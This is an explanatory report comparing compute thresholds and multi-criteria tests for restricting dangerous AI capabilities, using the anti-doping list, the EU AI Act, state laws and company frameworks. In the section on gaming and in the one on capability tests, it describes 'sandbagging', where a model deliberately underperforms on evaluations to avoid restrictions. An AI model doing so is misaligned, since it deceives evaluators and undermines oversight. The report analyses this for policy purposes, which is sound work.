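# Single thresholds and multi-criteria tests for restricting dangerous AI capabilities, with evidence from the anti-doping list

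## What does it mean to restrict an AI capability, and why compare it with doping?

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software or planning a chemical synthesis, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Governments and AI companies restrict some capabilities because they expect people to misuse them, or because they fear losing control of the systems that have them. They need a test, or rule, for deciding which capabilities are dangerous enough to restrict. Some tests use a single number, usually the amount of computing used to train a model, while others combine several criteria. Sport has long used a test of the second kind. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) decides which substances and methods to put on its Prohibited List, the yearly list of what athletes may not use, by checking whether they meet two of three written criteria.

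### Capabilities, models, uses and harms

Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define capabilities as the tasks that a person or an AI system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". A model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer. A system is one or more models together with the parts that make them usable, such as a chat window, a content filter or a connection to the web. Conditions matter because the same model may fail at a task when it has to answer at once, and succeed when its operator adds software tools and hours of computing time. Testers who try only the first set-up will conclude that the capability is absent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, stated that current tests could not rule out a given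 harmful capability.

A use is what somebody does with a capability. A bank's engineer who looks for flaws in the bank's payment software and a thief who looks for the same flaws put the same capability to different uses. Some uses lead to harm, in this case stolen money. A capability leads to harm only if someone has a motive and access to the model, and the victim has weak defences. When an AI system acts on its own, harm also depends on its propensity, meaning how inclined it is to use the capability.

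People disagree about whether the law should restrict AI capabilities themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 review, criticises AI companies' thresholds for treating capability as a stand-in for risk (the likelihood and severity of harm) and for often leaving out circumstances such as who the likely attackers are. For misuse, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends limits on expected harm, which depends on both what the model can do and how its developer releases it. In Reason, Del Schlangen's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that one American bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done.

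The best reply is that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and nobody can call the copies back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting risks as irreversible and the safeguards on such models as fairly easy to remove. It also reports that new AI models have raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. That figure doesn't count attacks, and a defender who finds a flaw can repair it. But if a government waits for attacks before acting, the model may already be on thousands of computers.

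### What a restriction can consist of

Designation is the official act of restricting a capability, a model or a substance. The consequences range from a required form to a prison sentence.

Disclosure is the mildest consequence. The developer may build and sell the model but has to tell a government about it. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, worked this way. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic operations. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it.

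Required safeguards go further, allowing the developer to release the model only with protective measures, such as filters that block certain requests or tighter security against theft of the weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a framework that requires stronger controls when one of their own models reaches a capability threshold. These frameworks, and the compute thresholds in law, govern what the developer must do. They cover in much less detail which customers may have the capability, a gap that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* aims to fill.

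The usual proposal for that gap is to give access only to vetted users. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which deals with cybersecurity, arranges the options along a spectrum. For low-risk capabilities, the developer promotes access and may even give the model away. For riskier ones, it checks who its customers are, lets approved defenders use the model in a supervised environment, or builds a weaker tool for wider distribution. At the most restrictive end, only the developer and governments may use the capability, which amounts to a ban on release for everyone else.

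A ban on development forbids anyone to build the system. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September 2026. Their bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause other advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from existing systems. Removal is attractive because it would leave the rest of the model in use, but researchers can't yet do it reliably. The research priorities listed by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues still include methods for making a model "unlearn" something so thoroughly that nobody can easily train it back in.

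The choice of restriction is separate from the choice of test, but whether a test is too strict or too lax depends on what happens to the models that meet it. A legislature could attach a reporting duty to a very broad test and do little damage, since a company whose model was designated by mistake would only have some extra paperwork. If the same test triggered a ban on development, the company may lose its product.

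### Five forms of test

Most tests for restricting a capability take one of five forms.

- A single threshold restricts whatever passes one measured value. The EU's AI Act contains one: it presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP pose systemic risk.
- A one-trait rule restricts whatever meets at least one of several listed criteria. The Sanders–Casar bill has such a rule beside its ban on superintelligence. According to Reason, it lists six "precursor" characteristics and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one.
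- A two-of-three rule restricts whatever meets at least two of three criteria, as on the anti-doping list.
- An all-criteria rule restricts only what meets every criterion on its list.
- An overall judgement gives an authority a list of criteria to consider, with no weights and no minimum number, and leaves the decision to the authority.

The last four are all multi-criteria tests, because each involves looking at two or more criteria before restricting anything.

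Whether a model is restricted can depend on the form of the rule, as an invented case shows. Suppose that a new model can study the control software of a common type of water pump and write a program that shuts the pump down. A regulator has three criteria: misuse could cause severe harm, the model lets people without expert training do what only experts could do before, and defenders would need more than a year to protect themselves. The regulator's staff find that a coordinated attack could leave several cities without water, so the model meets the severity criterion. In trials, only people who already understood industrial control systems got a working program out of the model, so it does not meet the expertise criterion. The pumps are old and replacing their software would take three years, so the model meets the defence criterion. The regulator's single threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP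 of training compute, and the developer used 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the model falls below it.

In one variation of this example, the pump manufacturer issues a repair that operators can install in a week, so only the severity criterion is still met. In another, there is no repair, but the developer trains the model for longer, to 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which makes it better at translating poetry but no better at attacking pumps.

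| Form of test | Original facts | Quick repair available | Longer training, no repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold (10<sup>26</sup> FLOP) | Not restricted | Not restricted | Restricted |
| One-trait rule | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| Two-of-three rule | Restricted | Not restricted | Restricted |
| All-criteria rule | Not restricted | Not restricted | Not restricted |
| Overall judgement | Authority decides | Authority decides | Authority decides |

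On the original facts, the one-trait and two-of-three rules restrict the model, but the single threshold and the all-criteria rule do not, even though nobody disputes any fact about the pumps. Under an overall judgement, one official might stress that cities would lose water and another that only experts could carry out the attack, and both would be applying the test correctly.

The single threshold gives odd results here partly because the regulator chose to measure training compute, which is a property of the whole model and is not a specific measure of what it can do to pumps. A threshold on the share of test pumps that the model can shut down, for example, would have tracked the danger more closely. It would still not have reflected the repair unless the testers had first installed it on their pumps.

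The three counting rules (one-trait, two-of-three and all-criteria) differ only in the number of criteria they require. Three yes-or-no criteria can combine in 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 ways. A one-trait rule restricts seven of these combinations, a two-of-three rule four, and an all-criteria rule one. With the same criteria, a two-of-three rule restricts everything an all-criteria rule does and more, and a one-trait rule restricts more still. With six criteria, as in the Sanders–Casar bill, there are 64 combinations, and a one-trait rule restricts 63 of them. Adding a criterion therefore makes a one-trait rule stricter and an all-criteria rule more lenient. Real models may cluster in a few of these combinations, and how often each rule leads to a restriction in practice depends on where they cluster.

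The wording of a criterion can matter as much as the number of criteria required. "Severe harm" needs a definition, which usually reintroduces a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, which limits the term to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. By that standard, a few days without water in several cities might not count. The pump model would then meet only the defence criterion, and the two-of-three rule would no longer restrict it.

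### Misses, false alarms and gaming

A test can err by leaving a dangerous item unrestricted (a miss) or by restricting a harmless one (a false alarm). If the pump attack would work, the all-criteria rule produced a miss. Banning a poetry model solely because it used 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have been a false alarm. Lowering a single threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Whether requiring two of three criteria improves on that trade-off depends on how reliable the criteria are and whether they tend to fail together.

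Gaming means changing behaviour or design to escape a test while keeping the advantage that the test was meant to restrict. For example, a developer games a training threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by stopping at 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> and recovering the lost ability by letting the model compute for longer on each question. A developer who stays below the threshold by training a smaller and weaker model is complying, because the advantage is given up. Gaming causes the test to miss a model it was meant to catch, and better measurement would not prevent this, because the developer's compute figure is already accurate.

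With AI, the system being tested may itself help to game the test, a possibility most regulators have never had to consider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word "sandbagging" for a model or system performing below its capabilities on an evaluation, potentially to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call for evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. Sandbagging threatens any criterion that relies on a model's test scores, whichever of the five forms the criterion takes. Training compute is less exposed because the figure comes from the developer's records, not the model's answers.

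### Why the anti-doping list

The Prohibited List is useful here because it is a multi-criteria test with a long record under pressure. Under WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), the latest version of rules that took effect in 2004, a substance or method becomes a candidate for the list if it meets any two of three criteria: performance, health and the "spirit of sport". WADA must publish the list at least once a year, after sending the draft to governments and sports bodies for comment, so there are many decisions to examine. The list also applies worldwide. Sport Resolutions' *WADA’s 2026 Prohibited List in force as of 1 January 2026* describes it as mandatory for everyone who has signed the Code, including international federations and national Olympic committees. Some of the people bound by the list work hard to get round it. *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*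 (Carveth, 2026) reports that WADA's president, Witold Bańka, concedes that doping will never disappear entirely. AI law has nothing comparable yet, since its first compute thresholds date only from 2023 and 2024. The comparison is limited, partly because a steroid has the same chemistry every year while developers keep changing what their models can do.

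## How do single thresholds for AI work, and where do they fail?

The main AI laws with a single threshold base it on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number with one multiplication, and a regulator can check it without running the model. But lawmakers care about what a model can do, and training compute is only a rough guide to that.

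### Counting the operations

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which is another word for its weights. Developers train it on text, which they divide into tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. For each token the computer multiplies once and adds once per parameter, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Hence the usual estimate:

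training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's line of 10<sup>25</sup> and a little over a third of California's line of 10<sup>26</sup>.

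An outsider can reach a similar figure from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. At that speed, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take about 53,000 chip-weeks, and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take 10,000 chips about a year. Real chips run well below their rated speed, so the calculation must also include the fraction of that speed they achieved. A cloud company that rents out the chips knows roughly how long they ran and can check a developer's figure without seeing the model.

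### What the laws attach to the number

The EU still presumes that models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP pose systemic risk, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. Under *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of the model's specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

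Developers of these models must evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can restrict a model's access to the market and fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Article 51 has no revenue condition, so a small company's model that crosses the threshold is classified the same way as one of Google's.

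California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Developers of these models must publish a short report with each new one, including its release date, intended uses and restrictions. They must also report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, in 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as a retreat from direct mandates towards transparency and reporting.

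A developer has heavier duties if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarize its risk assessments for each new model, and normally report every three months on the risks of models it uses internally. For these duties, the act is an all-criteria rule with two criteria, compute and revenue. The civil penalty, at most $1 million per violation, also applies only to developers above the revenue line. A well-funded startup with little revenue could therefore train a model using far more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and face no such penalty for skipping its report. The rules may become stricter, as Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

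New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two numbers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Developers above the revenue threshold must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Without that statement, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York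 Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much heavier restriction at the same threshold. Their Senate bill, S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would make every developer of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations join a testing programme at the Department of Energy, whatever the developer's revenue. The department could ask for the model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy such a model without taking part, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill has not become law, and LegisLetter's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists no action since the Senate referred it to committee on 29 September 2025.

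| Law or bill | Compute line | Second condition | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | None | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| New York RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | The legislature, with yearly reports from the new office starting in 2028 |
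| S. 2938 (not enacted) | 10<sup>26</sup> | None | The Secretary of Energy proposes, Congress approves by joint resolution |

The revenue condition is meant to spare companies that could not easily afford the paperwork, and has little to do with danger. In SB 53, the legislature raised it from $100 million to $500 million in response to the bill's opponents, according to the committee analysis in the California Assembly's *SB 53*.

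### The case for compute

A regulator has to choose which models to examine before it has examined any, and Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available basis for that choice. Their argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as its developer uses more compute for training. Models that predict better tend to be more capable, and some of their capabilities, such as automated hacking, are dangerous. More capable models also attract more users who rely on them, so their failures can do more harm.

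Developers can also tell whether a model will cross a compute threshold before they finish training it, because they reserve chips months ahead. Recital 112 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives this as a reason for requiring early notification. After training, checking the compute figure takes very little work compared with testing the model. Two engineers with the same records should get nearly the same figure, but they could argue for months about whether a model gives "expert-level" help with a weapon.

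A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, other things being equal, which reduces the benefit of evasion. Because compute is expensive, most universities and small firms fall below a high threshold and need no separate exemption.

Alternatives to training compute are harder to use as thresholds. Nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet, or count its users before release. "Effective compute", which adjusts training compute for improvements in training methods, follows capability more closely but is much harder to measure.

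Heim and Koessler want the threshold to serve only as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses it should have to notify the government and test the model, and the safeguards required should then depend on the test results. They accept some precautions based on compute alone, provided that the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. A false alarm therefore places a fairly small burden on the developer, but a dangerous model below the threshold doesn't trigger the tests that would have exposed it.

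The computer scientist Sara Hooker was the main early critic of compute thresholds. By Heim and Koessler's account, her 2024 paper questioned whether training compute tracks risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. They replied that she had misdescribed the existing rules and had paid too little attention to what a threshold is supposed to do. But Heim and Koessler also call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm, so the disagreement was less about the facts than about whether a crude proxy is good enough for a filter.

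Later work has largely accepted compute thresholds as a filter and focused on how to repair them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts that much of the criticism is reasonable, but says compute is still used because it makes it easy to pick out models for closer attention. It then looks for loopholes in existing laws and proposes ways to close them. By 2026, the dispute in Europe was mostly about where to set the threshold.

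### How dangerous models end up below the line

Some models fall below a threshold because training has become more efficient. Researchers keep finding cleaner data, better model designs and better training algorithms, each of which lets a developer get the same ability from fewer operations. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today and that the requirement halves every year. After two years it takes 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is below California's threshold, and after five years about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below the EU's, even if no developer tries to evade either one. Even if the change is gradual, as Heim and Koessler expect, someone still has to lower the threshold. California's legislators anticipated this problem, writing in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose "significant catastrophic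 risk" and need further legislation.

Distillation is a faster route. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Because the teacher has already learned to produce good answers, the student can come close to its performance with far fewer operations. If the teacher took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the student took 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, the student falls below every threshold in the table under a law that counts only its own training.

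The New York State Senate's original bill addressed this by treating a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version that Hochul first signed applied this clause if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million, and California's law has no such clause. New York's amended definition omits it. The EU's position is less clear. Recital 111, which Heim and Koessler quote, counts computation used to generate synthetic data. That seems to include the computation used to produce the teacher model's answers, but the recital does not mention the computation used to train the teacher.

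A model can also improve after training if its operator lets it compute for longer on each question, for example to try several approaches and check its own work. This extra computation doesn't change the training figure, and simply adding it to the total would not fix the problem. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so if the Llama model above wrote 100,000 tokens of reasoning about one problem, it would use about 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, or around two billionths of its training compute. That reasoning might decide whether the model solves the problem, yet it would barely change the total. The developer also cannot know in advance how long a customer will let the model run. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* cautions that the rate at which computation in use can substitute for computation in training could differ from task to task, so a law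 can't convert one into the other with a fixed factor.

Compute thresholds can also miss improvements from further training after the main run. Heim and Koessler cite research in which such improvements were worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At those rates, a model trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would perform like one trained with between 10<sup>26</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. California and New York count later training by the developer, but they define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Someone else who downloads an open model and trains it a little more on computer viruses would probably fall outside that definition.

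Wiener's vetoed bill had a separate line for such cases. According to the California Assembly's *SB 1047*, another committee analysis, it would have covered a new model made by training a covered model for at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> more operations. Even that line was very high for fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrower set of examples. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the compute of the main run. For a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, that is 10<sup>24</sup>, or a thirtieth of the amount in the bill.

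Finally, Heim and Koessler point out that there is no standard method for counting training compute. The EU's Recital 111 and both state laws include training after the main run. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, because the scaling laws describe only the main run, because the later part is small, and because many companies may fine-tune the same model many times. Their claim about size is out of date, since developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. If the main run takes 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and reinforcement learning adds half as much again, the total is 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so the choice of method decides whether California's law applies.

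A model's design can cause bigger discrepancies. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only that fraction. If a model has a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, the right estimate is 4.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, below the EU's threshold. An outsider who knew only the total number of parameters would get 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, twenty times higher and well above the threshold.

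The amount of compute used to train a model is hard to dispute only when it is well above or below the threshold. For a company whose estimate comes out at 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the details of measurement decide which law it must obey. Heim and Koessler think these details matter little, because the compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold every year. That is fair if the purpose is to follow a trend.

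### How many models cross, and which way the line should move

The EU meant its threshold to pick out the most advanced models. In 2024 only a handful of companies made models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). By April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass 10<sup>25</sup> within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), written for the regulatory news service MLex. Exact counts are hard to get because many leading developers keep their training figures secret. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies fall under SB 53, which uses the higher American threshold. That estimate can't be compared directly with the European one because it counts companies instead of models and depends on revenue as well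 as compute.

The number of models above a fixed threshold rises quickly because the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, or tenfold in about 20 months. If the EU raised its threshold from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> and the trend continued, the change would offset less than two years of growth.

According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to relieve their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026 a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note seen by MLex and reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had still not committed to a change,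 and the July text kept the old threshold.

Heim and Koessler give reasons both to raise a training-compute threshold and to lower it. Regulators should raise it if models just above it turn out to pose little risk, or if it begins to catch many small firms. They should lower it if better training methods let smaller runs produce dangerous capabilities. When both happen at once, raising the threshold misses more dangerous models and lowering it catches more harmless ones. The right direction also depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to identify the leading models should rise with the largest training runs. One meant to catch models that can help someone make a weapon should fall as training becomes more efficient, because the help is just as dangerous when many companies can offer it. Better defences could justify raising it again.

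California's Department of Technology must take up the same question by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, and recommend definitions that keep up with frontier AI. Under the act, it is to favour tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute has these strengths, so the department may well recommend keeping it as the measure and changing only the number. The act leaves any change to the legislature.

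### Thresholds on a test score

A regulator could instead set the single threshold on a test score, such as the share of test pumps that a model shuts down in the earlier example. This would deal with most of the failures above. The regulator would judge a distilled model, an efficiently trained one and one with extra hacking training by what each did to the pumps. If the testers gave the model plenty of time for each pump, the score would also reflect the effect of longer computation.

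Heim and Koessler agree that capability tests track risk better than compute does, and they prefer these tests for deciding on safeguards. SB 53 already combines compute thresholds with capability tests. It uses compute and revenue to identify large developers, who must then define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and test their models against them.

A capability test comes late and covers only one danger. By the time testers have a finished model, a thief could already steal its weights and the developer's staff may already be using it. A test on pumps doesn't measure a model's ability in biology, so the regulator needs a separate test and threshold for each danger. The regulator also has to fix the test conditions, including the tools and time allowed, or two laboratories will get different scores for the same model. Scores can also understate a model's ability, because testers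 may fail to elicit it or the model may deliberately underperform.

A short test can also give the wrong result by chance. Suppose the law restricts any model that solves at least half of 40 hacking tasks, and a model has a 55% chance of solving each one. If the tasks are independent, the model will solve fewer than half about one time in five and go unrestricted. With 400 tasks, this happens only about one time in fifty, but an expert may need days to build a single realistic task.

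## Which AI rules weigh several criteria at once?

A law that relied only on a compute threshold would not cover a dangerous model trained just below it, so the EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission designate such a model after considering several criteria. Other parts of the Act use multi-criteria tests to decide which uses of AI are high-risk, and AI companies have written their own tests to choose which dangerous capabilities to watch for. Few of these tests follow a single form. Some require every criterion on a short list to be met and leave a longer list to someone's judgement.

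### Models below the EU's compute threshold

Under Article 51, whose wording ai-act-law.eu reproduces, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The second is that the Commission decides its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* and Prighter's *Annex XIII*, tells the Commission to take seven criteria into account:

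- the number of parameters in the model
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens
- the training compute, or a substitute such as the estimated cost, time or energy of training
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images
- its results on capability tests, including how autonomously it works and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
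- the number of registered end-users

The Annex gives these criteria no weights and sets no minimum number that a model must meet. *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act, calls for "an overall assessment of the criteria". The figure of 10,000 business users determines only whether a model has a high reach, not whether it poses systemic risk.

The list would work poorly as a rule that restricts any model meeting a set number of criteria. The numbers of parameters and tokens determine training compute, so the first three criteria mostly measure the size of the training run. A threshold of three out of seven could therefore restrict a model merely for being large. None of the criteria covers a particular danger either, so a model's skill at breaking into computers counts only if it shows up in the capability tests.

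The distilled model from the previous section fell below the EU's threshold. If it nearly matched its teacher on hacking tests but had only 300 business customers, one official could designate it because of the test results, and another could decline to because it is small and has few users. Annex XIII supports either decision. Only this flexibility lets the Commission designate a distilled model, but it also makes the outcome hard to predict. A developer can estimate its training compute before it starts, but not how officials will weigh seven criteria against each other.

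It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model this way. Without published decisions, developers can only guess how much the test results would matter compared with, say, the number of users.

### Which risks count as systemic

Once a model falls under these rules, its developer has to work out which of its risks are systemic. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter divides the criteria for identifying systemic risks into essential and contributing characteristics.

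The three essential characteristics come from the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the companies that build on the model and to their customers. The impact can include harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights.

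The Code lists six contributing characteristics that make a risk more likely to be systemic: the risk grows with the model's capabilities, it grows with the number of users, the harm happens quickly, the harm sets off further harms, the harm is hard to reverse, and a few people or events can cause a great deal of harm. The Code does not specify how many of these a risk must have.

The essential characteristics form an all-criteria rule, while the contributing ones call for an overall judgement. AI-written scams, for example, grow with a model's capabilities and number of users, and they happen fast, but banks can often refund the victims. If irreversibility were essential, these refunds would be enough to rule out scams as a systemic risk. Because it is only a contributing characteristic, a developer could still conclude that they are one.

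Developers don't have to weigh these characteristics for the best-known dangers, because the Code lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet the European and Californian rules, includes the same four. The characteristics therefore matter mainly for deciding whether a developer should add a fifth.

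### High-risk uses and banned practices

The AI Act also regulates uses of AI, regardless of the underlying model. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, for which the Act requires human oversight and record-keeping, among other duties. Article 7 lets the Commission add a use that meets two conditions. The use must fall within one of the Annex's eight existing areas, such as employment, education or law enforcement, and it must pose at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed.

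To judge the second condition, the Commission considers eleven factors, again without weights. They include how widely people use the system, what harm it has already done, whether those affected can opt out, how easily someone can correct a bad outcome, and whether existing law offers a remedy. They also include the system's benefits, which few tests in this section consider. This is therefore an all-criteria rule with two criteria, and the second depends on an overall judgement.

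Under the first condition, the Commission cannot add a dangerous use that falls outside the eight listed areas, however badly it scores on the eleven factors. The Commission would have to ask the EU's legislators for a new law. Article 7 also lets the Commission remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that the removal doesn't lower the overall level of protection.

The EU's AI Act has written criteria for imposing duties on a use of AI, but none for banning one. Article 5 lists the banned practices, such as social scoring and building face-recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet. To add to this list, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have to amend the law. A company that breaks a ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

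The legislators first extended Article 5 in 2026, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Commission had proposed on 19 November 2025 mainly to simplify the Act. During the negotiations, Spain proposed banning an additional system. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Belgium supported Spain's aim but did not want it to delay the rest of the package. Parliament's position dates from 26 March, according to the timeline kept by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital legislation. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May and adopted the regulation on 8 July, and it took effect on 27 July, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. Its two new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

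The bans cover sexual or intimate images of people who have not consented, and child sexual abuse material. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, justified them in a statement carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, saying the EU needed tools to act against systems that "compromise fundamental rights or human dignity". His argument rests on values and includes no estimate of how much harm the bans would prevent.

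According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the ban covers any system intended to produce such material. It covers other systems only if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. A general image generator that could produce these pictures therefore remains legal if its safeguards are adequate. Because the second test considers the provider's precautions as well as the system's capability, it partly answers the objection that capability bans punish developers for what a system might do.

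### How OpenAI chooses what to track

Companies have to decide which dangers to test for before they can set a threshold for any of them. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI undertook to track a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
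- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: the same people could not cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI's rule requires a capability to meet all five criteria, so only one of the 32 possible combinations of met and unmet criteria qualifies. OpenAI found that three areas meet all five: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tests for these before every release that its framework covers. If a capability fails a criterion but still worries OpenAI, the company can make it a "research category". It promises to study the threats in these categories and develop better tests for them.

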